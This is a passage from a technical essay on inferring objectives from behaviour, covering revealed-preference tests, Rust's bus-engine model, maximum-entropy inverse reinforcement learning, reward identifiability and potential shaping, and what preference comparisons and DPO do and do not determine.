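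Random choices are more likely to look consistent when there are more goods. If the shop sells ten kinds of meat and ten kinds of vegetables at the same two prices, a random shopper would have to spend at least two-thirds of her money on the ten more expensive goods in both months to look inconsistent. Random shares across many goods tend to even out, so the chance of doing this falls to about 6% in one month and 0.4% in both, which means she almost always looks rational.

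Crawford and Tian proved the general result that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible spending patterns that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. The theorem requires relative prices to stay within fixed limits and to keep varying across goods. Any cycle that violates GARP must then include a step at which prices were higher on average across the goods, yet the shopper's actual basket cost no more. This requires spending to favour particular goods, and few random spending patterns favour them strongly enough.

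The effect is large with ordinary data. Crawford and Tian simulated random shoppers, using price variation from nearly a million grocery transactions in Denver. With 10 purchases, more than 90% of random spending patterns passed the test once there were 9 goods. With 50 purchases, 95% passed at 20 goods. Experimenters can make the test harder to pass by choosing the budgets, but some designs make it easier. With 20 goods and 25 purchases, one well-known design lowered the share that passed to 60%. Another design, which adjusts each budget so that the previous basket is exactly affordable, raised the share from 77% to 97% with 10 goods.

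Adding assumptions about preferences restores much of the test's power. With 24 goods and 10 purchases, 99.96% of random patterns passed. When Crawford and Tian also required preferences to separate into six groups of four goods, with the utilities of the groups adding up, only 0.5% passed. But a rational shopper can also fail this stricter test, for example because meat and vegetables go together in her cooking. A failure again has two possible explanations, as it did for Kalman: the choices may be irrational, or the analyst may have assumed the wrong form of objective. Chen and colleagues made a similar trade-off when they treated all meat as one good.

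### From random shocks to softmax choice

Afriat's index measures inconsistency but gives no probability for the next choice. Many decisions also involve a few separate options, such as going to work by car or by bus, and people who look the same in the data choose differently. In 1973 Daniel McFadden modelled such decisions with random utility. Each option i has a utility

uᵢ = vᵢ + εᵢ,

where the analyst can describe vᵢ in terms of things like time and price, and the shock εᵢ covers everything else. The commuter sees both parts and takes the option with the highest total.

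McFadden's formula for the choice probabilities depends on the distribution of the shocks. Suppose that they are independent, and that each falls below z with probability exp(−e⁻ᶻ). This is the Gumbel or extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The derivation, which Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out in full, takes three steps:

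1. Option i has a total utility below z with probability exp(−e^(vᵢ) e⁻ᶻ). Multiplying over all the options, the probability that every total is below z is exp(−S e⁻ᶻ), where S is the sum of e^(vⱼ) over all options j.
2. The probability density for option i to come out at exactly z, with all the others below it, is e^(vᵢ) e⁻ᶻ exp(−S e⁻ᶻ).
3. Integrating over every possible z gives P(i) = e^(vᵢ) / S.

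This is softmax choice. If the shocks are σ times as large, each v is divided by σ. The commuter never makes a mistake in this model, and the probabilities come entirely from what the analyst can't see. With only one choice per person, the analyst also can't tell whether the shocks are lasting differences between commuters or changes in one commuter's circumstances from day to day.

Under softmax choice, the ratio of two options' probabilities is P(i)/P(j) = e^(vᵢ − vⱼ), which doesn't depend on any other option. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the standard counterexample, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. Drivers have no reason to change, so half should still drive. But softmax keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one and gives the blue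 bus the same odds, so it predicts that only a third will drive.

The faulty assumption is that the shocks are independent. Someone who dislikes the red bus for a reason missing from the data will dislike the blue one for the same reason. Analysts can allow the shocks to be correlated, for instance by giving them a joint normal distribution, but then they have to compute the choice probabilities numerically because there is no simple formula.

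### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

McFadden's commuter makes a single choice that has no effect on later choices. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), John Rust extended the model to choices that do affect later ones. He studied one person, Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided, for each bus, whether to keep its engine or replace it. Rust obtained about ten years of monthly odometer readings and repair records for 162 buses and fitted his model to 104 of them.

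Zurcher replaced engines after about five years and 200,000 miles on average, but the mileage ranged from under 84,000 to over 387,000. Replacing an engine cost about $9,500 on newer buses and $7,500 on a group of 1975 buses, yet he replaced the engines on the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier. An economist who assumes he was minimising costs can infer that running costs rose faster on the newer buses.

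In a footnote, Rust contrasted his study with operations research, which starts from an objective and derives the best replacement rule. He solved the inverse problem: "I go backwards and infer the objective function". He chose to study Zurcher partly because it seemed reasonable to assume that Zurcher chose optimally. Zurcher had more than 20 years' experience, which gave him "plenty of time to learn", and he had a job to keep.

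Let x be the mileage since the last replacement, c(x) the monthly running cost, and RC the replacement cost. Keeping the engine gives a payoff of −c(x), and replacing it gives −RC − c(0), each plus its own shock. The running cost includes fuel, maintenance, and Zurcher's estimate of the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. Rust had no records of breakdowns or routine costs, so he could infer only the total running cost.

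With Gumbel shocks that average zero, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q(x, a)/σ), as in the static model. Q now includes the value of the future, and that value also changes. Next month Zurcher will again see the shocks before he chooses, so he can expect to do better than the best option does on average. The value of a state becomes

V(x) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(x, a)/σ).

With σ = 1 and two options each worth 0 on average, seeing the shocks before choosing is worth V = log 2, or 0.69.

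For example, in a simplified garage, an engine is either new or old. A new one costs nothing to run, an old one costs 2 a month, and replacing an old one costs 3. A new engine has a 10% chance each month of becoming old, the discount factor is 0.9, and σ = 1. If Zurcher considered only the current month, he would compare costs of 3 and 2 and replace an old engine 27% of the time. But a replacement also saves money in later months. When he counts those months too, replacing is worth −5.47 and keeping is worth −6.69, so he replaces an old engine 77% of the time.

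Rust inferred the costs from the percentages with a method he called the nested fixed point algorithm. An outer loop sets trial values for the costs. For each set of values, an inner loop solves the equations for V and Q, which give the probability of every decision in the record. The outer loop then adjusts the costs to make the record more probable. The taxi study used the same two loops.

### Reading values from choice frequencies

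Solving the forward problem for every guess is slow when there are many states. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid it. With σ = 1, the softmax formula is π(a|x) = exp(Q(x, a) − V(x)), which rearranges to

V(x) = Q(x, a) − log π(a|x).

The analyst can estimate π from the data as the fraction of engines in each state that Zurcher replaced, which provides information that the inner loop would otherwise have to compute.

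In the simplified garage, suppose the analyst knows everything except the running cost of an old engine, and sees that Zurcher replaces 77% of old engines. Since −log 0.77 is about 0.26, the value of having an old engine is V(old) = −3 + V(new) + 0.26. A new engine costs nothing until it becomes old, so after discounting, V(new) = 0.474 V(old). Solving the two equations gives V(old) = −5.21, which makes replacing worth −5.47. Odds of 77 to 23 mean that keeping is worth 1.22 less, or −6.69. The discounted future accounts for 0.9 × −5.21 = −4.69 of that, so the running cost is the remaining 2. The analyst can find it this way without solving for Zurcher's best policy.

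Rawat and Rust explain that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the analyst needs to solve only a few systems of linear equations, once, at the start. But the observed fractions are noisy, especially in states that seldom occur, such as engines with over 350,000 miles, and these errors carry over into the inferred costs. Aguirregabiria and Mira later reduced this problem by using the estimated costs to recompute the choice probabilities and repeating the procedure.

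### What the bus model takes for granted

The simplified garage can also show what happens when an assumption is wrong.

The model adds shocks to the payoff, which implies that whatever Zurcher noticed about an engine mattered equally at every mileage. It also treats the shocks as independent from month to month. According to Iskhakov's course notes, Zurcher saw many attributes of each bus that came into the shop, and Rust's data contained only a few. An engine that knocks in May will probably still knock in June. Zurcher would replace such engines early, so those that reached high mileage would be unusually sound. An analyst who treated each month's shock as new would tend to underestimate how fast running costs rise with mileage. Rawat and Rust say that economists adopted independence over time for computational reasons, and the extreme-value distribution for the formulas it provides.

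Under rational expectations, Zurcher's beliefs about how engines wear match the actual frequencies. If he wrongly believes that half of all new engines become old within a month, when only 10% do, replacement looks less worthwhile and he replaces only 51% of old engines. An analyst who assumes that he knows the true figure will infer a running cost of 1.16 instead of 2, and wrongly conclude that he minds running old engines less than he does. To tell the two explanations apart from his choices, the analyst must know either his beliefs or his objective. In professional tennis the objective is fairly clear. Rawat and Rust report that Anderson and co-authors assumed that servers want to win the game, inferred their beliefs about where to serve, and attributed their poor choices to distorted beliefs.

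Analysts usually take the discount factor as known. An analyst who sees Zurcher replace 77% of old engines and assumes that he ignores the future will infer a running cost of 4.22, because only a high immediate cost could then justify so many replacements. Rust tested whether Zurcher ignored the future by comparing a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 with one of 0. Such a test requires restrictions on the running cost, which Rust assumed followed a formula with a few unknown numbers. He concluded that the data clearly rejected the hypothesis that Zurcher ignored the future. The p-value was 0.053, which means that evidence at least this strong would appear about one time in twenty if the hypothesis were true. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) resolved some discrepancies in how the data had been processed and replicated the original estimates and tests. One reanalysis that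 corrected errors in the original work found a p-value of 0.078, so the evidence for foresight is modest.

The analyst must also fix part of the reward in advance, usually the payoff of one action in every state, because different rewards can produce the same choices. In the garage, that was the replacement cost of 3. If the analyst wrongly sets it at 4, the inferred running cost is 2.19, and the model still fits the 77% exactly. The error appears only when conditions change. If half of all new engines became old each month and Zurcher knew it, the correct model would predict that he replaces 51% of old engines, and the wrong one would predict 39%. Sometimes the setting suggests a natural value. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang assumed that a reader who abandons a story gets nothing more from it.

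Models that make assumptions like these have passed some demanding tests. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Todd and Wolpin, who fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treated group would behave. This is better evidence for a model than a close fit to past choices, because a model with the wrong replacement cost can also fit past choices closely.

### The same equations from entropy

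Machine-learning researchers derived Rust's equations without assuming any shocks. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, set out to predict an agent's actions from a few averages. In the garage, these could be the average number of replacements and the average number of months with an old engine. Usually no optimal policy reproduces such averages, because people aren't perfectly consistent, but many random policies do. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, to assume as little as possible beyond the averages.

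Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For probabilities πₐ it is −Σ πₐ log πₐ, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Causal entropy adds this up over time, conditioning each choice only on what the agent could have seen by then. The 2008 taxi study instead maximised the entropy of whole routes, which works when a turn always leads to the same street. When chance affects what follows an action, that method also counts randomness in the world as part of the entropy, and Rawat and Rust note that this makes the modelled agent too risk-seeking.

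To match the averages, the analyst gives each feature a weight, in effect a reward for every unit of it. In each state the problem is then to choose probabilities πₐ that maximise

Σ πₐ Qₐ − Σ πₐ log πₐ,

where Qₐ is the weighted sum of the features plus the value of what follows. Since the probabilities add up to one, the derivative for each action gives

Qₐ − log πₐ − 1 = a constant that is the same for every action.

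So πₐ is proportional to exp(Qₐ), which is softmax choice. Substituting it back gives the maximum value, log Σ exp(Qₐ), which is Rust's formula for V with σ = 1. For two options worth 0 each, the entropy of a fair coin toss adds 0.69, the same amount Zurcher gained by seeing the shocks.

Both methods also arrive at the same weights. Ziebart and colleagues adjust the weights until the model's averages match the observed ones, as in the taxi study. The gap between these averages is also the slope of the likelihood that an economist would maximise, so closing the gap maximises the likelihood. Kang proves more generally that the same reward and discount factor produce the same values, policy and distribution of data in both models if the shocks have mean zero and scale one and entropy has a weight of one.

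### Information, error or randomness

The equations make the same predictions about Zurcher's choices, but researchers have explained differently why those choices vary. In Rust's model, Zurcher never acts at random. His choices only look random to the analyst, who sees the odometer but not the rest of what Zurcher sees about the bus. Ziebart and colleagues justified using entropy as a principle of prediction. They proved that their policy has the lowest worst-case prediction error, measured by log loss, for a forecaster who knows only the dynamics and the averages. Later machine-learning researchers added entropy to the agent's own objective as a reward for acting unpredictably, partly so that an agent in training would keep trying every action. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about being unpredictable. They mention another derivation of the softmax formula, by Matějka and McKay, in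 which the chooser gives up some utility to learn about the options, and entropy measures how much.

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method treats the variation as error. It uses softmax choice but computes the values for an agent that expects never to err again. Under that assumption, the agent in the simplified garage would replace 81% of old engines instead of 77%.

The difference matters more for advice, because the same record and fitted costs support opposite recommendations. Suppose the company considers a rule that every old engine must be replaced. If Zurcher's choices reflect things he sees, the rule lowers the value of having an old engine from −5.21 to −5.70, because he can no longer keep the sound ones. If he keeps 23% of old engines simply by mistake, the value under his current behaviour is −6.46, and the rule raises it to −5.70.

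*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economics, an "inference culture" that tries to understand the world, with reinforcement learning, a "control culture" that tries to act in it. An engineer who wants a robot to perform well often has good reason to treat variation as error. Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on a simulated helicopter by adding noise to the actions of the optimal linear-quadratic controller for hovering. They inferred a cost from five of these noisy flights and computed the best controller for it. The new controller was guaranteed to do at least as well, on average, as the flights it had learned from, and it often did better. The variation in those flights was noise the researchers had added, so removing it could only improve performance.

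An analyst doesn't know in advance whether Zurcher used information missing from the record. Kang's equivalence holds for a fixed record of states and actions, so more observations of the same kind can't settle the question, but a richer record might. If adding notes on how each engine sounded made Zurcher's choices much easier to predict, that would mean he had been using information that the odometer readings left out.

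## Why do many objectives fit the same behaviour, and does preference feedback narrow them down?

In the simplified garage, an analyst could set the replacement cost at 4 instead of 3 and still fit Harold Zurcher's choices exactly. Softmax behaviour always leaves this kind of freedom. One reward that fits perfectly doesn't even require any inference, because it is just the logarithm of the observed policy:

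r̂(s, a) = log π(a|s).

We can check this with σ = 1. If every state has a value of zero under this reward, the future adds nothing, so Q(s, a) = log π(a|s). Softmax choice then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)) = π(a|s), which is the observed probability. The zero values are consistent with this Q, because V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)) = log Σₐ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0.

Zurcher replaces 77% of old engines, so this reward is −0.26 for replacing one and −1.47 for keeping it. The true costs in the example were 3 for replacing and 2 for keeping, so replacing was more expensive in the current month. The log of the policy still gives replacing the higher reward, because it counts all the later savings as part of this month's reward. An agent with this reward gains nothing by planning ahead. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement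 learning* that many inverse methods tacitly assume a short-sighted agent of this sort.

### Potential shaping

The log of the policy belongs to a large family of rewards. Give each state an arbitrary number h(s), its potential, and define

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s).

Using r_h subtracts h(s) from the Q of every action in state s, so the gaps between actions don't change, and neither does the policy. Over a whole run, the h added on entering each state cancels the h subtracted on leaving it, and only −h of the starting state remains. The extra term in the cart's cost had no effect for the same reason. Setting h(s) = V(s) gives the log of the policy.

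Ng, Harada and Russell described this transformation in 1999 and called it potential-based shaping. For softmax choosers with fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, two rewards produce the same policy only when they differ by potential-based shaping. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving this in economics, and Cao and colleagues with the version for entropy. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the action probabilities in each state add up to one, so even a complete record gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers undetermined, which matches the one free potential for each state.

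For example, suppose an agent in state A can stop and receive a reward of 1, or walk to state B and collect 2. Either way, the run then ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking is worth 1.8. A perfect optimiser walks, and a softmax chooser with σ = 1 walks 69% of the time. If h(B) = 2 and the other potentials are zero, walking earns 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 immediately, collecting earns 2 − 2 = 0, and stopping still earns 1. The agent still compares 1.8 with 1, so its behaviour doesn't change.

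Then the bridge to B collapses, and the agent knows that walking now leads nowhere. Under the true reward, walking is now worth 0 and stopping is worth 1. The optimiser stops, and the softmax chooser walks only 27% of the time. An analyst who had inferred the shaped reward would still think the agent gets 1.8 for setting out, and would predict that it walks as often as before.

The prediction fails because the agent gets the shaped reward for setting out, whether or not it reaches B. If it got the reward for arriving at B, it would no longer get it once the bridge was gone, and the prediction would be right. Ng and co-authors defined shaping in that second way, with a term that depends on the state reached, and showed that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. But as long as every walk ends at B, we can't tell from behaviour whether the agent values the walk or the arrival.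 For this reason, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward depend on the next state, and found structure that earlier analyses had missed. They characterised the ambiguity exactly for three kinds of agent: perfect optimisers, softmax agents that allow for their own future randomness, and softmax agents that expect to act optimally from then on. Earlier work had not covered the last kind.

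Some randomness in the choices helps the analyst estimate how much better one option is than another. A perfect optimiser's choices show only that walking is at least as good as stopping. Even a reward of zero for everything would fit them, since every action would then be optimal. The softmax chooser stops 31% of the time, so the gap between walking and stopping is the log of the odds, log(69/31), or about 0.8 in units of σ. The gap can only be given in units of σ because multiplying both the reward and σ by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

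### What it takes to single out one reward

Magnac and Thesmar's remedy is to fix the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action. Kang gives a short proof that this is enough. If a₀ is the anchor in state s, then with σ = 1

V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γ E[V(s′)] − log π(a₀|s),

where the expectation is over the states that follow a₀. This gives one linear equation for each unknown value. Once the analyst has solved them, the other rewards follow in the same way as Zurcher's running cost did in the garage, where replacement was the anchor.

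Economists often set the anchor's reward to zero. The only action in state B is to collect. An analyst who sets the reward for collecting to zero, and correctly sets the reward for stopping to 1, will infer a reward of 1.8 for walking. This is the shaped reward that failed when the bridge collapsed.

Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", and is right that it rules out no behaviour, since every softmax policy is optimal for some reward that satisfies it. But Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", and a wrong anchor can still make predictions wrong, as it did in the garage example. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) gives the same warning. According to Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, a prediction is independent of the normalisation only if every equivalent version of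 the model gives the same answer.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, tested a normalisation from an earlier model of US farmland. In that model, Scott had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero because the literature offered little guidance on their size. They used farmland resale prices as a separate measure of how much owners valued each state, and rejected the assumption that these costs were zero. The original and corrected models predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns. But their predictions differed, even in direction, for a rise in the cost of replanting, which a tax on fertiliser might cause. The test also relied on assumptions about how land markets set prices.

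Another remedy is to assume a formula for the reward. For example, the analyst might assume that the agent cares only about coins, values each at θ, and gets one for stopping and two at B. The observed gap of 0.8 must then equal 1.8θ − θ, so θ = 1, and the prediction for the collapsed bridge is correct. But if the agent also enjoys walking, the formula has no term for that, and the analyst will conclude that the agent values coins more than it does.

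Machine-learning researchers have often restricted the reward differently, letting it depend only on the state and not on the action. Fu and co-authors (2018) trained a network to separate such a reward from the shaping term. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The separated reward was good enough to train a new crawling gait, whereas a robot trained by a method without the separation failed completely. According to Kang, the theoretical guarantee holds only if the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches its exact optimum, and the ambiguity returns if any of these conditions fails.

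The analyst can also avoid such assumptions by observing the agent in a second environment. With the bridge standing, the log odds of walking give

r(walk) + 0.9 r(collect) − r(stop) = 0.8,

and with the bridge down they give

r(walk) − r(stop) = −1.

Subtracting one from the other gives 0.9 r(collect) = 1.8, so collecting is worth 2. The analyst still can't detect an amount added to both options at A, but that amount doesn't affect any choice, because no action leads back to A.

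Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if two agents share a reward but face sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and a different one in the second can produce the same shaped reward, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. One agent may be enough if its surroundings change and it adapts, according to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A known deadline can also replace the second environment, as it did for the reactor.

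Inferring a reward from behaviour in two environments requires the reward to be the same in both. A commuter who changes route after moving house may also have changed jobs, so the two routes may reflect different rewards. The environments also need to differ substantially, because when they are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

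Some predictions don't require a unique reward. The table shows how often the softmax chooser in state A would walk after various changes, as predicted from the true reward and from the shaped one.

| Change | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 69% |
| Collecting pays 1 more | 85% | 85% |
| The reward for collecting doubles | 93% | 69% |
| The discount factor falls to 0.5 | 50% | 69% |
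| Walking leads nowhere | 27% | 69% |

Adding a fixed amount has the same effect under both rewards, but doubling does not, because the shaped reward for collecting is zero and stays zero when doubled.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out which predictions, in general, don't depend on the normalisation. An analyst can predict behaviour after a fixed amount is added to a payoff or an action is removed. Predictions usually do depend on the normalisation if the dynamics change, a payoff changes by a percentage, or one group receives another group's payoffs. A correct formula for the reward can remove this dependence in some of these cases.

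One of their examples concerns a subsidy that pays a percentage of firms' entry costs. To estimate the model, the analyst must fix some payoff in advance, such as the scrap value a firm receives when it leaves the market. If the true scrap value is positive and the analyst sets it to zero, entering looks less attractive than it was. The estimated entry costs must then be low, or even negative, to explain why firms entered, and the predicted effect of the subsidy can have the wrong sign.

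Behaviour also reveals how much better one policy is than another by the agent's own objective, if the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) proved that the log of the policy can replace the unknown reward in this comparison, because shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. In the example, always walking is worth 0.8 more than always stopping, both under the true reward (1.8 − 1) and under the log of the policy (−0.37 + 1.17).

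When the data don't determine a prediction, an analyst can report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues compute such ranges in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, and the ranges narrow as the analyst adds mild assumptions.

### What comparisons determine

When a rater compares two complete responses, no later steps follow the choice, so the discounted term in potential shaping disappears. Only −h(s) remains, which is constant for each state, and in feedback training the state is the prompt. The same result follows directly from the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences in reward. If the formula is right and the raters share one objective, enough comparisons determine every difference in reward between responses to the same prompt, but not a constant c(x) that the reward model might add to every response to prompt x.

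So comparisons do narrow the objective down, but partly because they are used to recover only total values, not the reward for each step. Suppose a rater in the earlier example chooses between two whole runs, "stop" and "walk, then collect". We can infer from the answers that the totals differ by 0.8, but not whether the 1.8 comes from walking or from collecting. Similarly, a language model writes a response one fragment of a word at a time, and comparisons of finished responses don't determine how the score divides among the fragments. That doesn't matter as long as developers score only finished responses.

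The constant c(x) does not affect the trained policy when training treats each prompt separately. The exact solution for that policy is π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies both exp(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels. The constant also does not affect which response a developer keeps when they sample several responses to one prompt and choose the one with the highest score.

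Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores matters when scores from different prompts are compared. Suppose a reward model gives two emails scores of 3 and 1, and two answers to a tax question scores of −4 and −6. Both pairs differ by 2, so in each case the model predicts that raters prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. The raters' comparisons don't show that the emails are better than the tax answers, or that either tax answer is bad. A developer who discards every response that scores below zero would be relying on constants that those comparisons don't determine.

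Percentages have the same problem. In Gao's example, a day warms from 1°C to 11°C, a rise of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvin. A percentage improvement in average reward likewise depends on an arbitrary zero. The difference in average reward between two policies on the same prompts avoids this problem because the constants cancel.

The constants can also affect behaviour when a response influences the next prompt, as it does in a conversation. Suppose one reply scores half a point less than another but steers the user towards a topic on which the reward model happens to score everything two points higher. A policy trained to maximise the total over the conversation would choose the lower-scoring reply, although no rater preferred it or the topic. Potential shaping would subtract a compensating amount when the conversation enters the new state, but the reward model's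 constants include no such correction.

### From the trained policy back to the reward

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and co-authors introduced in 2023, makes use of the missing constant. Taking logs of the exact solution gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

Multiplying by β and rearranging,

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The reward is the KL weight times the log ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy, plus a constant for the prompt. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, but the constant drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula:

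P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β log [π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)] − β log [π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)])).

Developers can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons directly. If β = 0.5 and training doubles the probability of response A and halves that of B, the implied reward gap is 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, so raters should prefer A two times out of three.

This formula is the inversion from the start of the section, applied to a single step. If the reference policy gave every response the same probability, the formula would reduce to β times the log of the policy, plus a constant. It has the same weakness as evidence of what an agent is pursuing, because any language model that gives every response some probability is exactly optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref), whether or not anyone trained it on preferences. In direct preference optimisation, the information about what people want comes from the raters'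 choices, which the formula only converts into probabilities.

### Responses that nobody compared

Even within one prompt, comparisons determine the difference in reward between two responses only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If raters compare A with B and B with C, adding those two differences gives the difference between A and C. If they compare only A with B and C with D, the difference between A and C is undetermined. Raters see a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so almost all differences are undetermined.

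A neural network fills in the scores that the preference data leave undetermined by giving similar scores to responses that it represents as similar, including responses to different prompts. This is the parametric remedy with a network in place of the formula, and it works only if raters also judge those responses to be similar. The data also leave the size of a score difference undetermined when raters are unanimous. If everyone prefers A to B, a larger difference always fits the data slightly better, so the fitted size depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large scores.

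The KL penalty limits the harm from reward errors where the raters' data leaves gaps, but it can't always prevent it. Suppose β = 0.5 and the reference policy produces a certain response once in a million times. If the reward model mistakenly scores that response 10 points above everything else, its odds rise by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The exactly optimal policy would then produce it more than 99% of the time. Training by sampling might never come across the response, but the policy would then avoid the error only by luck, since the raters' data didn't rule it out.

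In direct preference optimisation, the comparisons also fail to determine a single policy. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B 10% each and all other responses 80%, and raters compare only A and B, preferring A two times out of three. With β = 0.5, a trained policy that gives A 16%, B 4% and the rest 80% fits the comparisons perfectly. So does one that gives A 8%, B 2% and the rest 90%, because A is still four times as likely as B. The second policy lowers the probability of the preferred response from 10% to 8% and raises the probability of responses that nobody judged.

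## Who has to know how the world responds to actions?

Suppose an operator runs the self-heating reactor from earlier with a gain of 3, which implied a ratio q/r of 3. An observer who doesn't know that the reactor heats itself would set a = 0 in the formula q/r = k² − 2ak/b and get 9, because without self-heating, an operator would use a gain that high only if they minded errors a great deal.

Three parties may or may not know the dynamics. The chooser, here the operator, acts on a belief about them. The observer assumes a model of them to infer the objective. The learner, a person or machine that later acts on the inferred objective, needs a model of them to plan. Classical inverse optimal control assumed that all three had the same correct equations. The table shows what an observer infers from a gain of 3 when that assumption doesn't hold.

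| Operator believes | Observer assumes | Operator's true q/r | Inferred q/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | a = 1 | 3 | 3 |
| a = 1 | a = 0 | 3 | 9 |
| a = 0 | a = 1 | 9 | 3 |
| a = 0 | a = 0 | 9 | 9 |

The table does not include the reactor's actual value of a. To infer the objective, the observer has to know what the operator believes about the reactor. If the operator is mistaken, an observer who shares the mistake infers the right objective, while one who knows the physics perfectly does not. The observer's own mistakes about the reactor are easier to catch because they can be checked against the temperature record, which cannot show what the operator believed. At a gain of 3, the temperature deviation shrinks at rate 2, whereas an observer who believed that a = 0 would expect rate 3.

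Suppose the operator was right about the reactor and the observer wrongly inferred a ratio of 9. A learner who knows that a = 1 and plans with that ratio will choose a gain of about 4.2, which makes the operator's cost function about 7% higher than a gain of 3 would. A learner who shares the observer's belief that a = 0 will choose the operator's gain of exactly 3, because the errors in a and the ratio cancel. They cancel only while the reactor stays the same. If a new heater doubled b, the operator would lower the gain to about 2.3, but this learner would leave it at 3.

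### How bad can a small mistake be?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how far an inferred reward can be from the true reward when the analyst's model of the chooser is wrong. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. They concluded that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors".

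A coin toss shows why this is true of the dynamics. Suppose someone can bet on a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, but the analyst thinks the coin is fair. The analyst can take any reward that fits the person's choices, add 1,000 whenever a bet comes up heads, and subtract 1,000 whenever it comes up tails. If the coin were fair, these changes would average zero, so the analyst finds that the new reward fits the choices equally well. With the real coin, they make each bet worth an extra 20 on average, which may outweigh everything else the person cares about. Swapping the signs gives another reward that fits equally well but makes each bet worth 20 less.

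With large enough additions, these two rewards rank policies in nearly opposite orders, so they are nearly 1 apart. At least one of them must be about 0.5 or more from the truth. With larger additions, the argument still works if the coin lands heads 50.1% of the time. So the analyst can't guarantee an error below 0.5, however small the mistake about the dynamics.

A wrong discount factor has the same effect. Suppose the analyst assumes 0.9 when the true factor is 0.91, and considers a reward function that gives +900 for entering a room and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.9 the two rewards cancel after discounting, as in potential shaping. At 0.91 each visit has a net value of −10, and at 0.89 it would be +10. Again, the analyst can make the rewards as large as necessary.

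These are the worst cases among all the rewards that fit. An analyst who prefers small rewards or allows only a few terms would have no reason to add 1,000 to a coin toss. In the reactor, where only one number is unknown, an observer who assumes a = 0.99 infers a ratio of 3.06 instead of 3. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and co-authors in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the models improved. They also cite an algorithm by Viano and co-authors that aims to reduce the harm from mistaken dynamics.

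An analyst may be wrong about the form of a person's discounting as well as its rate. Someone might choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. No constant discount factor fits both choices, because the extra day multiplies the value of the $110 by the same factor each time. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t days away by 1 + kt, fits both. With k = 0.25, tomorrow's $110 is worth $88 today, while $110 in 31 days is worth $12.57 and $100 in 30 days is worth $11.76. As Skalse and Abate note, behavioural scientists have a good deal of evidence for this pattern, but most inverse methods assume a constant factor. An analyst who assumes one would have to treat the reversal as an error or a change of objective. Evans and co-authors developed an inverse method for people who discount in roughly this hyperbolic way.

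### Using the record in place of a model

A record of what people did usually also includes what happened next. Methods that economists and machine-learning researchers call model-free use this information to avoid estimating the dynamics. A model-based method estimates the probabilities of the states that might follow an action, then uses them to compute E[V(s′)], the average value of those states. A model-free method instead estimates this average by fitting a function to the values of the states that did follow in the record.

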